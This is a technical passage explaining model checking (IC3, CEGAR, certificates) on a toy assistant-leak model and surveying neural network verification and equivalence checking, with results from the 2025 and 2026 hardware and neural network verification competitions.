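For the original assistant, the program finds that state 100 leads to a bad state, and then that the starting state 000 leads to 100. This gives the short counterexample "read, send".

In the approval-first design, F1 starts as "l = 0", and the bad predecessor is again 100, with a particular draft. No starting state leads to it. The narrowest blocking clause would exclude only this state with this draft. To generalise the clause, the program drops conditions one at a time, keeping each change only if the clause still holds at the start and after one step. It can drop all 97 conditions on the draft and then those on l and a, leaving "r = 0". This clause holds after one step because the assistant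 cannot both get approval and read in that time.

The program opens F2, also with "l = 0", and tries to carry "r = 0" forward. This fails because an assistant with approval can read, so the state 100 comes up again as a bad predecessor in F2. This time the program cannot drop the condition on a, so it learns "r = 0 or a = 1". No bad predecessors remain. The program opens F3, and the new clause carries forward, which makes F2 and F3 equal. Both are now "l = 0, and r = 0 or a = 1". This formula is true at the start, every action preserves it, and it excludes all leaks, so it is an inductive invariant that proves the property, and the program found it without going through the drafts.

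The clause "r = 0" excludes so much that it fails in later frames, a small example of what Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) call over-generalisation in *A-IC3*. Under-generalisation is the opposite problem, where a clause excludes so little that the program keeps finding nearly identical bad predecessors. Zhou and colleagues added a simple learning algorithm that chooses how hard to generalise as the proof develops. On 914 test problems, their program solved 26 to 50 more than the versions they compared it with. The solver still checks every clause, so the learning affects only the order and effort of the search.

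Bradley reports that IC3 is often slower than bounded model checking at finding bugs, but that in industry it has found deep bugs that other formal techniques could not. Its small queries also need little memory. Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* that a solver usually answers these queries within milliseconds. When they replaced their specialised solver with a general-purpose one, the number of problems solved fell from 606 to 564 out of 840.

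### Refining a coarse model

The IC3 search showed that the draft message was irrelevant. Another approach is to leave such details out from the start and restore them only if they turn out to matter. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this in 2000 in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, and the method is known as CEGAR. It works with both BDDs and solvers, and researchers have since adapted it to language models.

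The program groups the real states and treats each group as one state of a coarse model. One group leads to another if at least one real state in the first leads to a real state in the second. The coarse model is therefore an over-approximation, and its counterexamples may be spurious. For example, Clarke and colleagues take a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and merge green and yellow into "go". Green leads to yellow, so "go" leads to itself, and the coarse light can stay at "go" forever. This appears to refute "the light always turns red again", but the real light has no such run.

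In the approval-first design, a coarse model might track only r and l:

- The first counterexample is "read, send". The program tries it on the real model and finds that the assistant cannot read at the start. It splits the group with r = 0 and l = 0 according to whether there is approval.
- The next counterexample is "approve, read, send". The real assistant can perform all three actions, but the send does not leak. The program splits the group with r = 1 and l = 0 in the same way.
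- The coarse model now has no run that leaks, so the real one has none either. The draft message never entered the model.

If the real model could have followed one of these counterexamples to a leak, the program would have reported it as a genuine bug. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split that leads to the smallest suitable model is NP-hard, so their program uses a faster method that may split more than necessary. The program forms the first groups by putting together values that satisfy exactly the same conditions in the system's description. In one example with two variables that each range from 0 to 2, this reduces nine combinations to five groups.

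They tried the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 single-bit memory elements and 10,000 lines of SMV code. Neither their enhanced NuSMV nor a recent version of SMV could verify it. With abstraction, the program found a subtle error after three refinements. CEGAR saves less work when the property depends on more details of the design. If almost every variable matters, refinement makes the coarse model nearly as large as the real one, and the work on the earlier versions is extra.

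### Answers that another program can check

A model checker is a complicated program and may have bugs. An engineer can replay a counterexample to see whether it is real, but can't do the same with a bare "verified". An inductive invariant makes that result checkable too. Anyone with a SAT solver can check that "l = 0, and r = 0 or a = 1" holds at the start, that every action preserves it, and that it excludes leaks, regardless of how the model checker found it.

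*Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general format for such certificates. The model checker produces a second circuit, called a witness circuit, with its own safety property. Three SAT checks establish that the witness circuit can match every start and step of the original, and that the witness circuit's property implies the original one. Two more establish that the witness circuit's property is inductive. Another quick check confirms that the definitions of the witness circuit's starting values are not circular.

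The organisers made these certificates compulsory for bit-level problems in 2024. Checking the answers of that year's winner, rIC3, added 34% to its total running time on the problems it solved. Across all entrants, the witness circuits averaged 1.74 times the size of the originals. Participants told the organisers that writing a correct model checker took substantially more effort than adding certificates to it.

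Certificates also make it safer to let an AI system modify the checker. In *IC3-Evolve*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to the code of an IC3 program. They accepted a change only if it improved performance and independent tools could confirm every answer the new version gave on the test problems. The language model is not used when the finished checker runs. Passing these tests does not prove that the new code is correct on other problems, but the checker can produce a certificate for each of those too.

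### The 2025 competition

The Hardware Model Checking Competition, which began in 2007, is the main public comparison of these programs. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) describes its thirteenth edition. Each program had one hour per problem, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory. For the safety tracks, the organisers removed the problems that every entrant could solve within ten seconds and limited how many problems could come from any one family. The success rates are therefore for fairly difficult problems and would be higher on easy designs.

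| Track | Problems | Winner | Solved | Proofs | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-level safety | 330 | rIC3 | 274 | 175 | 99 |
| Bit-level liveness | 264 | nuXmv | 220 | 113 | 107 |
| Word-level safety, without arrays | 330 | rIC3 | 267 | 170 | 97 |
| Word-level safety, with arrays | 310 | Pono | 165 | 110 | 55 |

Bit-level problems describe a circuit using single yes/no values, while word-level problems keep the bits of each number together, and arrays represent memories. Of the 594 bit-level problems, 86 were not solved by any program, and neither were 171 of the 640 word-level problems. nuXmv was the only competitor in the liveness track, although the organisers also ran a past winner for comparison.

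The independent checkers rejected 9 of the 992 certificates for bit-level proofs and 23 of the 833 bit-level counterexamples. A faulty certificate leaves the user without evidence for the answer, though the answer may still be correct. All of rIC3's bit-level answers passed. The organisers left the date of the next edition open, and the *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) include no report of a 2026 competition, so these results appear to be the latest.

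Su and colleagues explain that the competition version of rIC3 runs 16 searches in parallel, of which 11 use IC3 with different settings, four use bounded model checking and one uses k-induction. They describe it as relatively inefficient on arithmetic because it breaks every number into separate bits. In their tests on 840 problems, rIC3's IC3 engine solved 606. AVR, which reasons about each number as a whole, solved only 353, but 22 of those were problems that no other program in the comparison could solve. Neural networks consist almost entirely of arithmetic, so a program's good results on circuits are weak evidence that it could handle a neural network.

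## Verifying a neural network over a continuous set of inputs

A neural network that classifies images takes in thousands of numbers and returns a score for each possible label. It runs once and stops, so its specification covers a single step. For every input in some region, the output must satisfy some condition. The region is often a photograph and all images whose colour values are close to the photograph's, and the condition is that the correct label keeps the highest score. Researchers call this property local robustness. A deviation is an image in the region that gets a different label.

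Such a region contains too many images to list. If colour values are real numbers, it contains infinitely many. Even if they are whole numbers, changing each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 pixel colour image by at most one unit allows 3^3072 images, or about 10^1466.

Verification programs describe sets of points with inequalities, because BDDs work on yes/no variables and so don't suit this problem either. The simplest set is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each number, so 6,144 limits describe the whole region of images. A polyhedron can also relate numbers to each other, as in x1 + x2 ≤ 1. A linear bound limits one quantity by a weighted sum of others. All three are symbolic, since a short description represents infinitely many points.

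The search resembles computing reachable states, with layers in place of steps. The program starts with the input region, computes a set that contains every possible output of the first layer, and does the same for each layer after it. It doesn't have to reach a fixed point, because the network has a fixed number of layers. Unlike a BDD, which describes a set exactly, these shapes usually over-approximate the set of possible outputs.

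### A network small enough to work by hand

Most of the networks in this research use a unit called a ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them make a small network:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), for x between −1 and 1

This is the absolute value of x, so y is never more than 1. Suppose the specification is y ≤ 1.5.

Interval arithmetic keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. Both relu(x) and relu(−x) are between 0 and 1, so it gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. This range is correct but too wide to prove the specification. The method doesn't account for the fact that the two units can't both return 1, since one would need x = 1 and the other x = −1.

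Linear bounds keep the connection to x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of relu(x) never rises above the line that joins its two ends, so relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Likewise, relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the specification.

Splitting the region at x = 0 gives the exact answer. For x ≥ 0, the first unit returns x and the second returns 0, so y = x. For x ≤ 0, y = −x. The function is linear on each half, so even interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1.

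Linear bounds are too loose for some networks unless the input range is split. For example, the network relu(x) − relu(2x)/2 always returns 0, but linear bounds on its two units show only that the output is at most 1/2. If the range is split at 0, both units are linear on each side, so the two terms cancel exactly.

A related shape is the zonotope, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines by a centre and a matrix of generators. Each number in the set is a central value plus a weighted sum of noise terms, and each noise term can be anything from −1 to 1. A linear layer only rescales and adds these terms, so it causes no error. For a ReLU, the program chooses a line and adds a new noise term for the gap between the line and the true function. In the small network, x can serve as the first noise term:

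relu(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + e1/4

relu(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + e2/4

The sum is 1/2 + (e1 + e2)/4, which is between 0 and 1, and both limits are exact. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes how a ReLU is stable, and needs no new noise term, if a program can tell that its input is always positive or always negative in the region. A large network can still accumulate very many noise terms. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the usual compromise is to limit their number, which saves time but loses precision.

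The errors of interval arithmetic can grow quickly with depth. Suppose the network goes on to compute |2y − 1|, again with two ReLUs, and repeats this operation several times. The true output stays between 0 and 1, but the upper limit from interval arithmetic doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8, and reaches 1,024 after ten layers. The linear bounds give an upper limit of exactly 1 at every layer.

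The same textbook describes a proof that every network has an approximation on which interval arithmetic is precise. However, the approximating network is probably exponential in size, so the result is of little help with an already trained network.

### Exact encodings and NP-completeness

A program can avoid approximation by describing each ReLU exactly and using a solver to search for an input that violates the specification. For an SMT solver, p = relu(x) becomes "either x ≥ 0 and p = x, or x < 0 and p = 0". In the small network, the solver searches for an x between −1 and 1 with p + q > 1.5, where q = relu(−x). If x ≥ 0, this requires x > 1.5, and if x < 0, it requires −x > 1.5. Both are impossible, so the specification holds.

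Mixed-integer programming, a method from operations research, expresses the same choice with a variable d that has to be 0 or 1:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ x, p ≤ d, p ≤ x + 1 − d

With d = 1, these inequalities leave only p = x, and with d = 0 they leave only p = 0. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper limits together restrict p to at most (x + 1)/2, which is the linear bound from the example above. Replacing the yes/no choice with a continuous range therefore turns the exact encoding into the looser linear bounds, but makes the problem much easier to solve.

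A network with n ReLUs can have 2^n combinations of choices. The ten folded layers above have only 20 ReLUs, but the graph of their output is a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying networks with such piecewise linear units is NP-complete. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

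A set of test problems by Edoardo Manino shows one half of the reason. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain how each problem turns a SAT formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The following version uses as many units as Manino's:

- Each variable of the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1.
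- Each clause becomes one unit. For "x1 or not x2 or x3", the unit is relu(x2 − x1 − x3). With inputs of 0 and 1, it returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- Each variable also gets two units, which compute relu(x) − relu(2x − 1). This is 0 at x = 0 and at x = 1, and positive everywhere in between. The second output is the sum over all variables, so it is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

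The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every SAT problem quickly. The other half of the argument is that once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, only linear inequalities remain, and a program can check those quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. Four tools solved all 100 of Manino's problems in 2026, although the largest formulas had only 100 variables. For networks with smooth units such as the logistic function, Naseer and colleagues point out that the general theory of such functions is undecidable, so no procedure can settle every question in it.

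### Branch and bound

The leading tools combine cheap bounds with splitting, in a scheme known as branch and bound:

1. The program looks for a counterexample by starting from a point in the region and repeatedly nudging it in the direction that makes the output worse.
2. If this fails, the program computes bounds on the output. If they satisfy the specification, the region is finished.
3. Otherwise, the program splits the problem into two parts and treats each in the same way.

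Like counterexample-guided refinement, this method adds detail only where the coarse description was not good enough. It is also complete in principle for ReLU networks, because once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the bounds are exact.

A program can split either the input region or the state of a ReLU. Splitting the input region works well if the network has only a few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case, have five inputs and advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Halving each range once for an image with 3,072 colour values would produce 2^3072 parts. For image classifiers, programs therefore usually split ReLUs instead, and only the ones that are not already stable.

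The most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led at the University of Illinois. The α in its name refers to the choice of lower bounds. Any line a·x with a between 0 and 1 lies on or below relu(x), and the best slope depends on the property. In the small network, slopes of 0 for both units prove only y ≥ 0, which is too weak to establish y ≥ x/2 when x is positive. A slope of 1/2 for the first unit and 0 for the second proves y ≥ x/2 directly. The program tunes millions of these slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of calculation that trains networks. The β refers to how the tool includes the on/off choices from earlier splits in the bounds. Both calculations run on graphics processors, which can handle many parts of the problem at once.

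Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, added a step that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a region before the next split. The team reported that this more than halved the running time on one family of control problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, instead borrows from SAT solvers by treating the on/off state of each ReLU as a yes/no variable and learning from contradictions.

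### Classical model checkers and BDDs on neural networks

Researchers have also applied an older method, model checking, directly to neural networks. Naseer and colleagues believe that their 2020 program, FANNet, was the first to do this. FANNet could determine some things that most verifiers don't: how much noise a network tolerates before its answer changes, which inputs are most sensitive, and whether the same noise affects one class more than another.

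FANNet could handle only small networks because of state explosion. If each of five inputs can take 21 noise values, there are about four million combinations, and the model must also include the calculation for each. FANNet's 2023 successor shrinks the transition system and divides the input region into segments that the model checker examines separately. Naseer and colleagues report that it was up to 8,000 times faster and could handle networks with about 80 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It could analyse the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each, but the biggest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million.

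BDDs are most likely to be practical for binarised networks, whose weights and signals take only two values. Suppose a unit adds up n yes/no inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and returns 1 if the total reaches a threshold. After i inputs the running total has at most i + 1 possible values, so the unit's BDD has at most n(n + 1)/2 tests, or 5,050 for 100 inputs. Shih, Darwiche and Choi built BDDs for small binarised networks in 2019. A network's BDD makes it easy to count exactly how many inputs in a region get the wrong label, whereas a single counterexample shows only that at least one does.

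With general weights, the diagram can be much larger. A unit can compare two 16-bit numbers by giving their bits the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, positive for one number and negative for the other. Its diagram needs 47 tests if it tests corresponding bits together, starting with the most significant, and more than 65,000 if it tests all the bits of one number first. Hosaka, Takenaga and colleagues proved in the 1990s that some weighted threshold functions need diagrams whose size grows exponentially with the square root of the number of inputs, whatever the order of the tests.

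In a dense layer, every unit receives every input but weighs them differently, so an input order that gives a small diagram for one unit may give a large one for another. A diagram for the whole network also has to keep track of all the units' running totals together. With ten binarised units and 100 inputs, there could be as many as 2^50 combinations of totals halfway through, or about 10^15. A network with enough layers can also compute the same function as any circuit, including a multiplier, whose diagrams are exponentially large in every order. Specific trained networks may have smaller diagrams, but the structure of a dense layer doesn't guarantee this.

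Linear bounds work poorly on binarised networks for a different reason. Each unit jumps between two values at a threshold, and no straight line follows a jump closely. In the 2026 competition, no tool proved any of the 45 properties of three binarised networks that recognise traffic signs. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, so at most nine could have been true.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

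The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared these tools every year since 2020. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 sets of problems and the extended track had nine. Kaulen and colleagues list α,β-CROWN first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List.

The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in the regular track. Each problem consists of a network, an input region, a condition on the output, and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won again, as it has every year since 2021. Out of 3,373 regular problems, it proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, solving 94% in total. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Almost a third of the problems came from safeNLP, a set with very small networks. Without that set, α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

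Its results on seven of the sets show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 100 labels (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier, 200 labels (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
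| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

ACAS Xu is a good measure of progress. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and PyRAT took less than six seconds on each of the first 50.

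The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, including some that allowed changes to all 150,528 colour values, but it failed on more than a third of the problems for vision transformers that are about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because the people who proposed the transformer problems had removed those that simple bounds could already solve, as they had for CIFAR-100. Another reason is that transformers contain an operation called attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Linear bounds handle such products less well than they handle ReLUs.

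Most of the other problems also concern small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by 1/255 of its range. That region contains about one part in 10^6468 of all possible images of that size. Most possible images are meaningless static, so the fraction exaggerates how little the proofs cover, but the proofs still don't apply to a new photograph. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a stop sign", so people can only take a picture whose label they already know and require that small changes to it don't change the network's classification. Networks with a few meaningful inputs allow broader specifications. In one set of problems in the competition, the task is to determine whether a safety condition holds throughout a bounded state space. The networks in that set are controllers with two to six inputs and at most 4,000 parameters.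 The competition covers networks that run once, and a separate competition, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, covers networks in a control loop.

Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way for the 2026 competition. One of them labelled 85% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that for 60% of the images the label was correct and would stay the same under changes of up to 2/255 per colour value. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 58% and 35%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, 5% of the 60,000 checks ended without an answer.

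### How far to trust a "verified" answer

Hardware model checkers now have to supply certificates with their proofs, but neural network verifiers don't. The organisers of the neural network verification competition check counterexamples by running the network on them. They can detect a false "verified" result only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

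In the regular track, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, on a set of problems whose makers had deliberately hidden hard-to-find counterexamples. Vibecheck had none. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write Vibecheck over two months. Vibecheck's record is good evidence that it works, but nobody has independently checked its 1,947 proofs one by one.

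A mistake could go unnoticed on the vision transformer problem set. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This could be an advance, but the set contains almost no properties with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

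Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers are based on exact real arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds after each operation. An input very close to the boundary can therefore violate the specification in one calculation and satisfy it in the other. Since 2026, the competition rules have required a counterexample to lie exactly inside the input region. If its output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a rival tool that reported a proof. PyRAT can account for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

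### The distance to language models

The safeNLP problems come closest to language. Their specifications concern recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, or asks for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, this list is reduced to 30 numbers, and a small network classifies it. For each sentence, Marco Casadio and colleagues generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contained all the variants' lists. The verifier has to prove that every point in the box gets the same label.

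It found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes. Some of these may not matter, because a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A proof is also limited, because a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. The verified part has about 4,000 parameters and does not include the language model that produces its inputs.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies related methods to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This version is roughly the size of VGG-16. The paper certifies properties of attention inside single layers, for small disturbances around a handful of samples. The guarantee covers an intermediate calculation, not the text that the model produces.

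Current language models are far larger. The leading American developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, around 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Size is only one of the obstacles, as the small transformers showed. A language model also feeds each word it writes back into its input, so a proof about one pass through the network covers only the next word. And there is no natural definition of a small change to a prompt, as there is for an image.

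*Vertex-Softmax* (2026), which tightens the bounds for the attention operation, describes what researchers do for large language models instead of verifying the network itself. Some researchers prove properties of a wrapper, a program around the model that filters its prompts. Others give statistical guarantees for prompts drawn from a known distribution, run large collections of tests, or monitor the model in use. None of these methods bounds the worst case of the network's own computation.

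## Proving that two systems behave alike

A company that has approved one version of a system will often want to replace it with an updated, compressed or retrained one. The approved version can serve as the specification for the replacement, so nobody has to write a list of properties to check. A deviation is then any input, or sequence of inputs, on which the new version behaves differently.

### Running two finite systems in step

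For finite systems, a program can build the product of the two versions. Each state of the product pairs one state from each version, and both versions receive the same input at each transition. The program then searches for a reachable pair whose outputs differ. The path to such a pair is a counterexample. If there is no such pair, the versions give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. Burch and colleagues credit Coudert, Berthet and Madre with running this search on BDDs in 1989, for machines whose next state depends only on the present state and the input.

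Whether two designs are equivalent depends on which outputs the engineer compares. For example, the repaired office assistant can't send after reading without approval, and the approval-first one can't read without approval. Neither design ever leaks. The three actions are the inputs, and an action that a design doesn't allow changes nothing. The product reaches only five of the 64 pairs of states, and l = 0 in both designs in all five, so the designs are equivalent if l is the only output. If r is an output too, they differ after one step, because "read" sets r to 1 in the repaired design and leaves it at 0 in the other.

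The product has twice as many variables as either version, so the variable order matters here too. Suppose each version has n bits, and each bit always equals its counterpart in the other version. The BDD for this set of pairs has 3n tests if every bit is next to its counterpart in the order, and 3(2^n − 1) if all the bits of one version come first. A program benefits from the similarity only if it tracks which parts correspond, and the same is true for neural networks.

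### Systems that can choose their next step

Comparing sequences of actions can miss a difference when a system has a choice of next steps. Suppose the old assistant reads a record and can then either summarise it or send it. In the new version, reading leads either to a state where the assistant can only summarise or to one where it can only send. Both versions can produce only the sequences "read, summarise" and "read, send". But a user who asks for a summary after the assistant has read the record can always get one from the old version, and sometimes can't from the new one.

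Strong equivalence, also called bisimulation, detects this. Two states are strongly equivalent if each can match every action of the other, and the states they reach are again strongly equivalent. Burch and colleagues compute this relation on BDDs as a fixed point. Their procedure starts with all pairs of states and repeatedly removes those in which one state has an action that the other can't match. In the example, the first round removes every pair that contains the old assistant after reading, because no state of the new version allows both summarising and sending. Reading therefore takes the old assistant to a state that is in no remaining pair, so the second round removes the pair of starting states, which means the versions are not equivalent.

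Weak equivalence is a looser relation that ignores internal steps, so a visible action matches the same action with any number of internal steps before or after it. An update that adds internal bookkeeping can pass this test even though it fails the strict one.

### Allowing the new system to do less

Many updates are meant to remove behaviour. The repaired assistant is not equivalent to the original, because it no longer leaks, so an equivalence check would report the repair as a deviation. Language containment is the better test, because it allows the new system to do less than the reference but not more. The repaired assistant passes this test against the original. The original fails it against the repaired assistant, with the counterexample "read, send".

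Burch and colleagues compute containment for automata that run forever. An automaton accepts a sequence if its run passes through marked states infinitely often. The program builds the product of the two systems and checks that whenever the new system's run meets this condition, the reference's run does too. The reference must be deterministic, with exactly one next state for each action. Otherwise it might have several runs for the same sequence, and the check would report a failure if one of them did not meet the condition, even if another did.

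The marked states also help catch systems that do nothing, which might otherwise pass a containment check. An engineer can mark only the reference states in which no request is waiting. The reference then accepts only sequences in which it keeps clearing its requests, so an update that stops answering requests fails the check.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

A verifier can also run two neural networks side by side. Both receive the same input x from some region, and the verifier computes bounds on f(x) − g(x), where f is the approved network and g is the new one. The obvious method is to bound each output separately and subtract, but it works badly even on the two-unit network from the previous section:

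f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose compression rounds one weight, so that g(x) = relu(0.9x) + relu(−x). The true difference is 0.1 × relu(x), which is between 0 and 0.1.

- **Separate bounds.** Each output ranges from 0 to 1, so subtracting gives a difference between −1 and 1. These ranges are exact, and tightening them is impossible. They are no help because they don't record that both networks received the same x.
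- **Direct bounds.** The first units receive x and 0.9x, which differ by at most 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so their outputs also differ by at most 0.1. The second units receive the same input and return the same output. The total difference is between −0.1 and 0.1.

With a tolerance of 0.15, the direct bounds are enough to prove that the networks agree, but the separate bounds are not. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* illustrates that separate bounds can't even prove that two identical copies of a network agree.

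In a deeper network, the verifier carries the difference from layer to layer. If the two versions of a layer have weights W and V and receive u and v, their results differ by

Wu − Vv = W(u − v) + (W − V)v

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. Both stay small if the weights are close. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) credits Paulsen, Wang and Wang with introducing this approach, called differential verification, in 2020.

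### Similar scores and the same answer

Two networks are equivalent within a tolerance if their outputs for the same input never differ by more than that amount. Users of a classifier usually care more about its top choice, and top-1 equivalence requires both networks to pick the same label for every input. Neither property implies the other. If scores of 0.51 and 0.49 become 0.49 and 0.51, the label changes although each score has moved by just 0.02. Adding 10 to every score changes no label but exceeds any tolerance below 10. Teuber and colleagues proved that checking top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, which was already known for equivalence within a tolerance.

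If no label's score differs by more than t between two networks, the top label's lead over any other shrinks by at most 2t, so a label that leads by more than 2t in one network is also the top label in the other. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule to extend a robustness proof for a pruned network, which has fewer parts and is easier to verify, to the original network.

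The rule doesn't help near a decision boundary, where the lead can be almost zero. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference slowed down their top-1 checks. They therefore proposed requiring the same label only where the reference network is confident. A confidence of 90% implies a lead of at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, over every other label. The label then can't change if each score moves by less than 1.1. This makes proofs over large regions possible, but they don't cover the inputs on which the reference is unsure, where an update is probably most likely to change the answer.

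### The tools and the networks they can handle

Teuber and colleagues built these ideas into a tool called VeryDiff. They compared it with other equivalence checkers and with α,β-CROWN, the general verifier that wins the annual competition. Each question in the table is whether a pruned network stays within a tolerance of the original throughout a region.

| Networks | Size | Questions | VeryDiff: proved / refuted | α,β-CROWN: proved / refuted |
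|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 inputs, about 13,000 parameters | 306 | 150 / 153 | 121 / 150 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 inputs, two layers of 100 units | 701 | 352 / 62 | 175 / 110 |

The test gave each tool two minutes per question on a single processor thread, which handicapped α,β-CROWN because it normally runs on graphics processors. Even so, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digit networks. On confidence-based questions about small networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff completed 77 proofs and α,β-CROWN completed 18. The largest networks in the study had three layers of 1,024 units, or about 2.9 million parameters.

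VeryDiff does not account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, so the team left out quantised networks, which store each weight with fewer digits. *MUC-G4* (2025) covers them. It records why certain combinations of active and inactive units are impossible in the original network and checks whether the same reasons hold in the compressed one. These reasons carried over better to quantised networks than to pruned ones, probably because pruning disturbs the pattern of active units more.

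Language models are far larger than any of these networks, but Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, made the problem manageable by asking only whether two programs that run the same model with the same weights compute the same function. Their tool, EMERGE, compares the steps of a model in Hugging Face's Transformers library with those in vLLM, a program built for speed. In GPT-2, for instance, the two programs store a weight matrix in different layouts and use different operations to multiply by it.

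EMERGE runs both versions, looks for intermediate results that match, and proposes a rule that would explain each match. An SMT solver proves some of the rules. For operations whose inner workings are hidden, the tool relies on random tests, so a result of "equivalent" is not always proven. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems, which developers confirmed. It does not cover updates that change the weights.

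### Comparing one controller with itself

The same techniques can compare a network with itself on two related inputs. TwoSafe, the tool in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, does this for pairs of nearby inputs anywhere in the input space. For example, if an input number can range from 0 to 1 and its two versions may differ by up to 0.1, TwoSafe writes them as 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05p and 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05q, where e, p and q range from −1 to 1. Because both versions share the term 0.45e, they can differ only in their p and q terms.

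A useful classifier can't give both inputs in every such pair the same label, because some pairs lie on opposite sides of a boundary between labels. TwoSafe therefore requires the labels to match only when the network is confident about both inputs. It handled networks 500 ReLUs wide and others with six layers of 50, whereas the previous best method could handle only about 15 ReLUs.

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, applied a similar comparison to controllers that learned by trial and error. They studied three systems. Pensieve picks one of six quality levels for the next segment of a streamed video, CMARS divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users, and Aurora adjusts how fast a computer sends data. Earlier studies had checked such controllers around individually chosen inputs. The new framework, diffRL,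 covers a whole range of inputs at once:

1. It makes two copies of the controller. One receives x and the other receives x + s, where s is a small change within fixed limits.
2. It lists the pairs of actions that would violate the property. For example, Pensieve should not respond to a faster connection by lowering the quality by three or more levels. There are six such pairs.
3. For each pair, a solver searches for an x and an s that make the first copy choose the first action and the second copy choose the second.

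The property fails exactly when at least one search succeeds, so splitting it into separate searches does not change the result. Once both actions are fixed, the condition that an action has the highest score is a few linear inequalities, which existing verifiers can handle. Aurora's output is a continuous number, so diffRL compares the two outputs directly.

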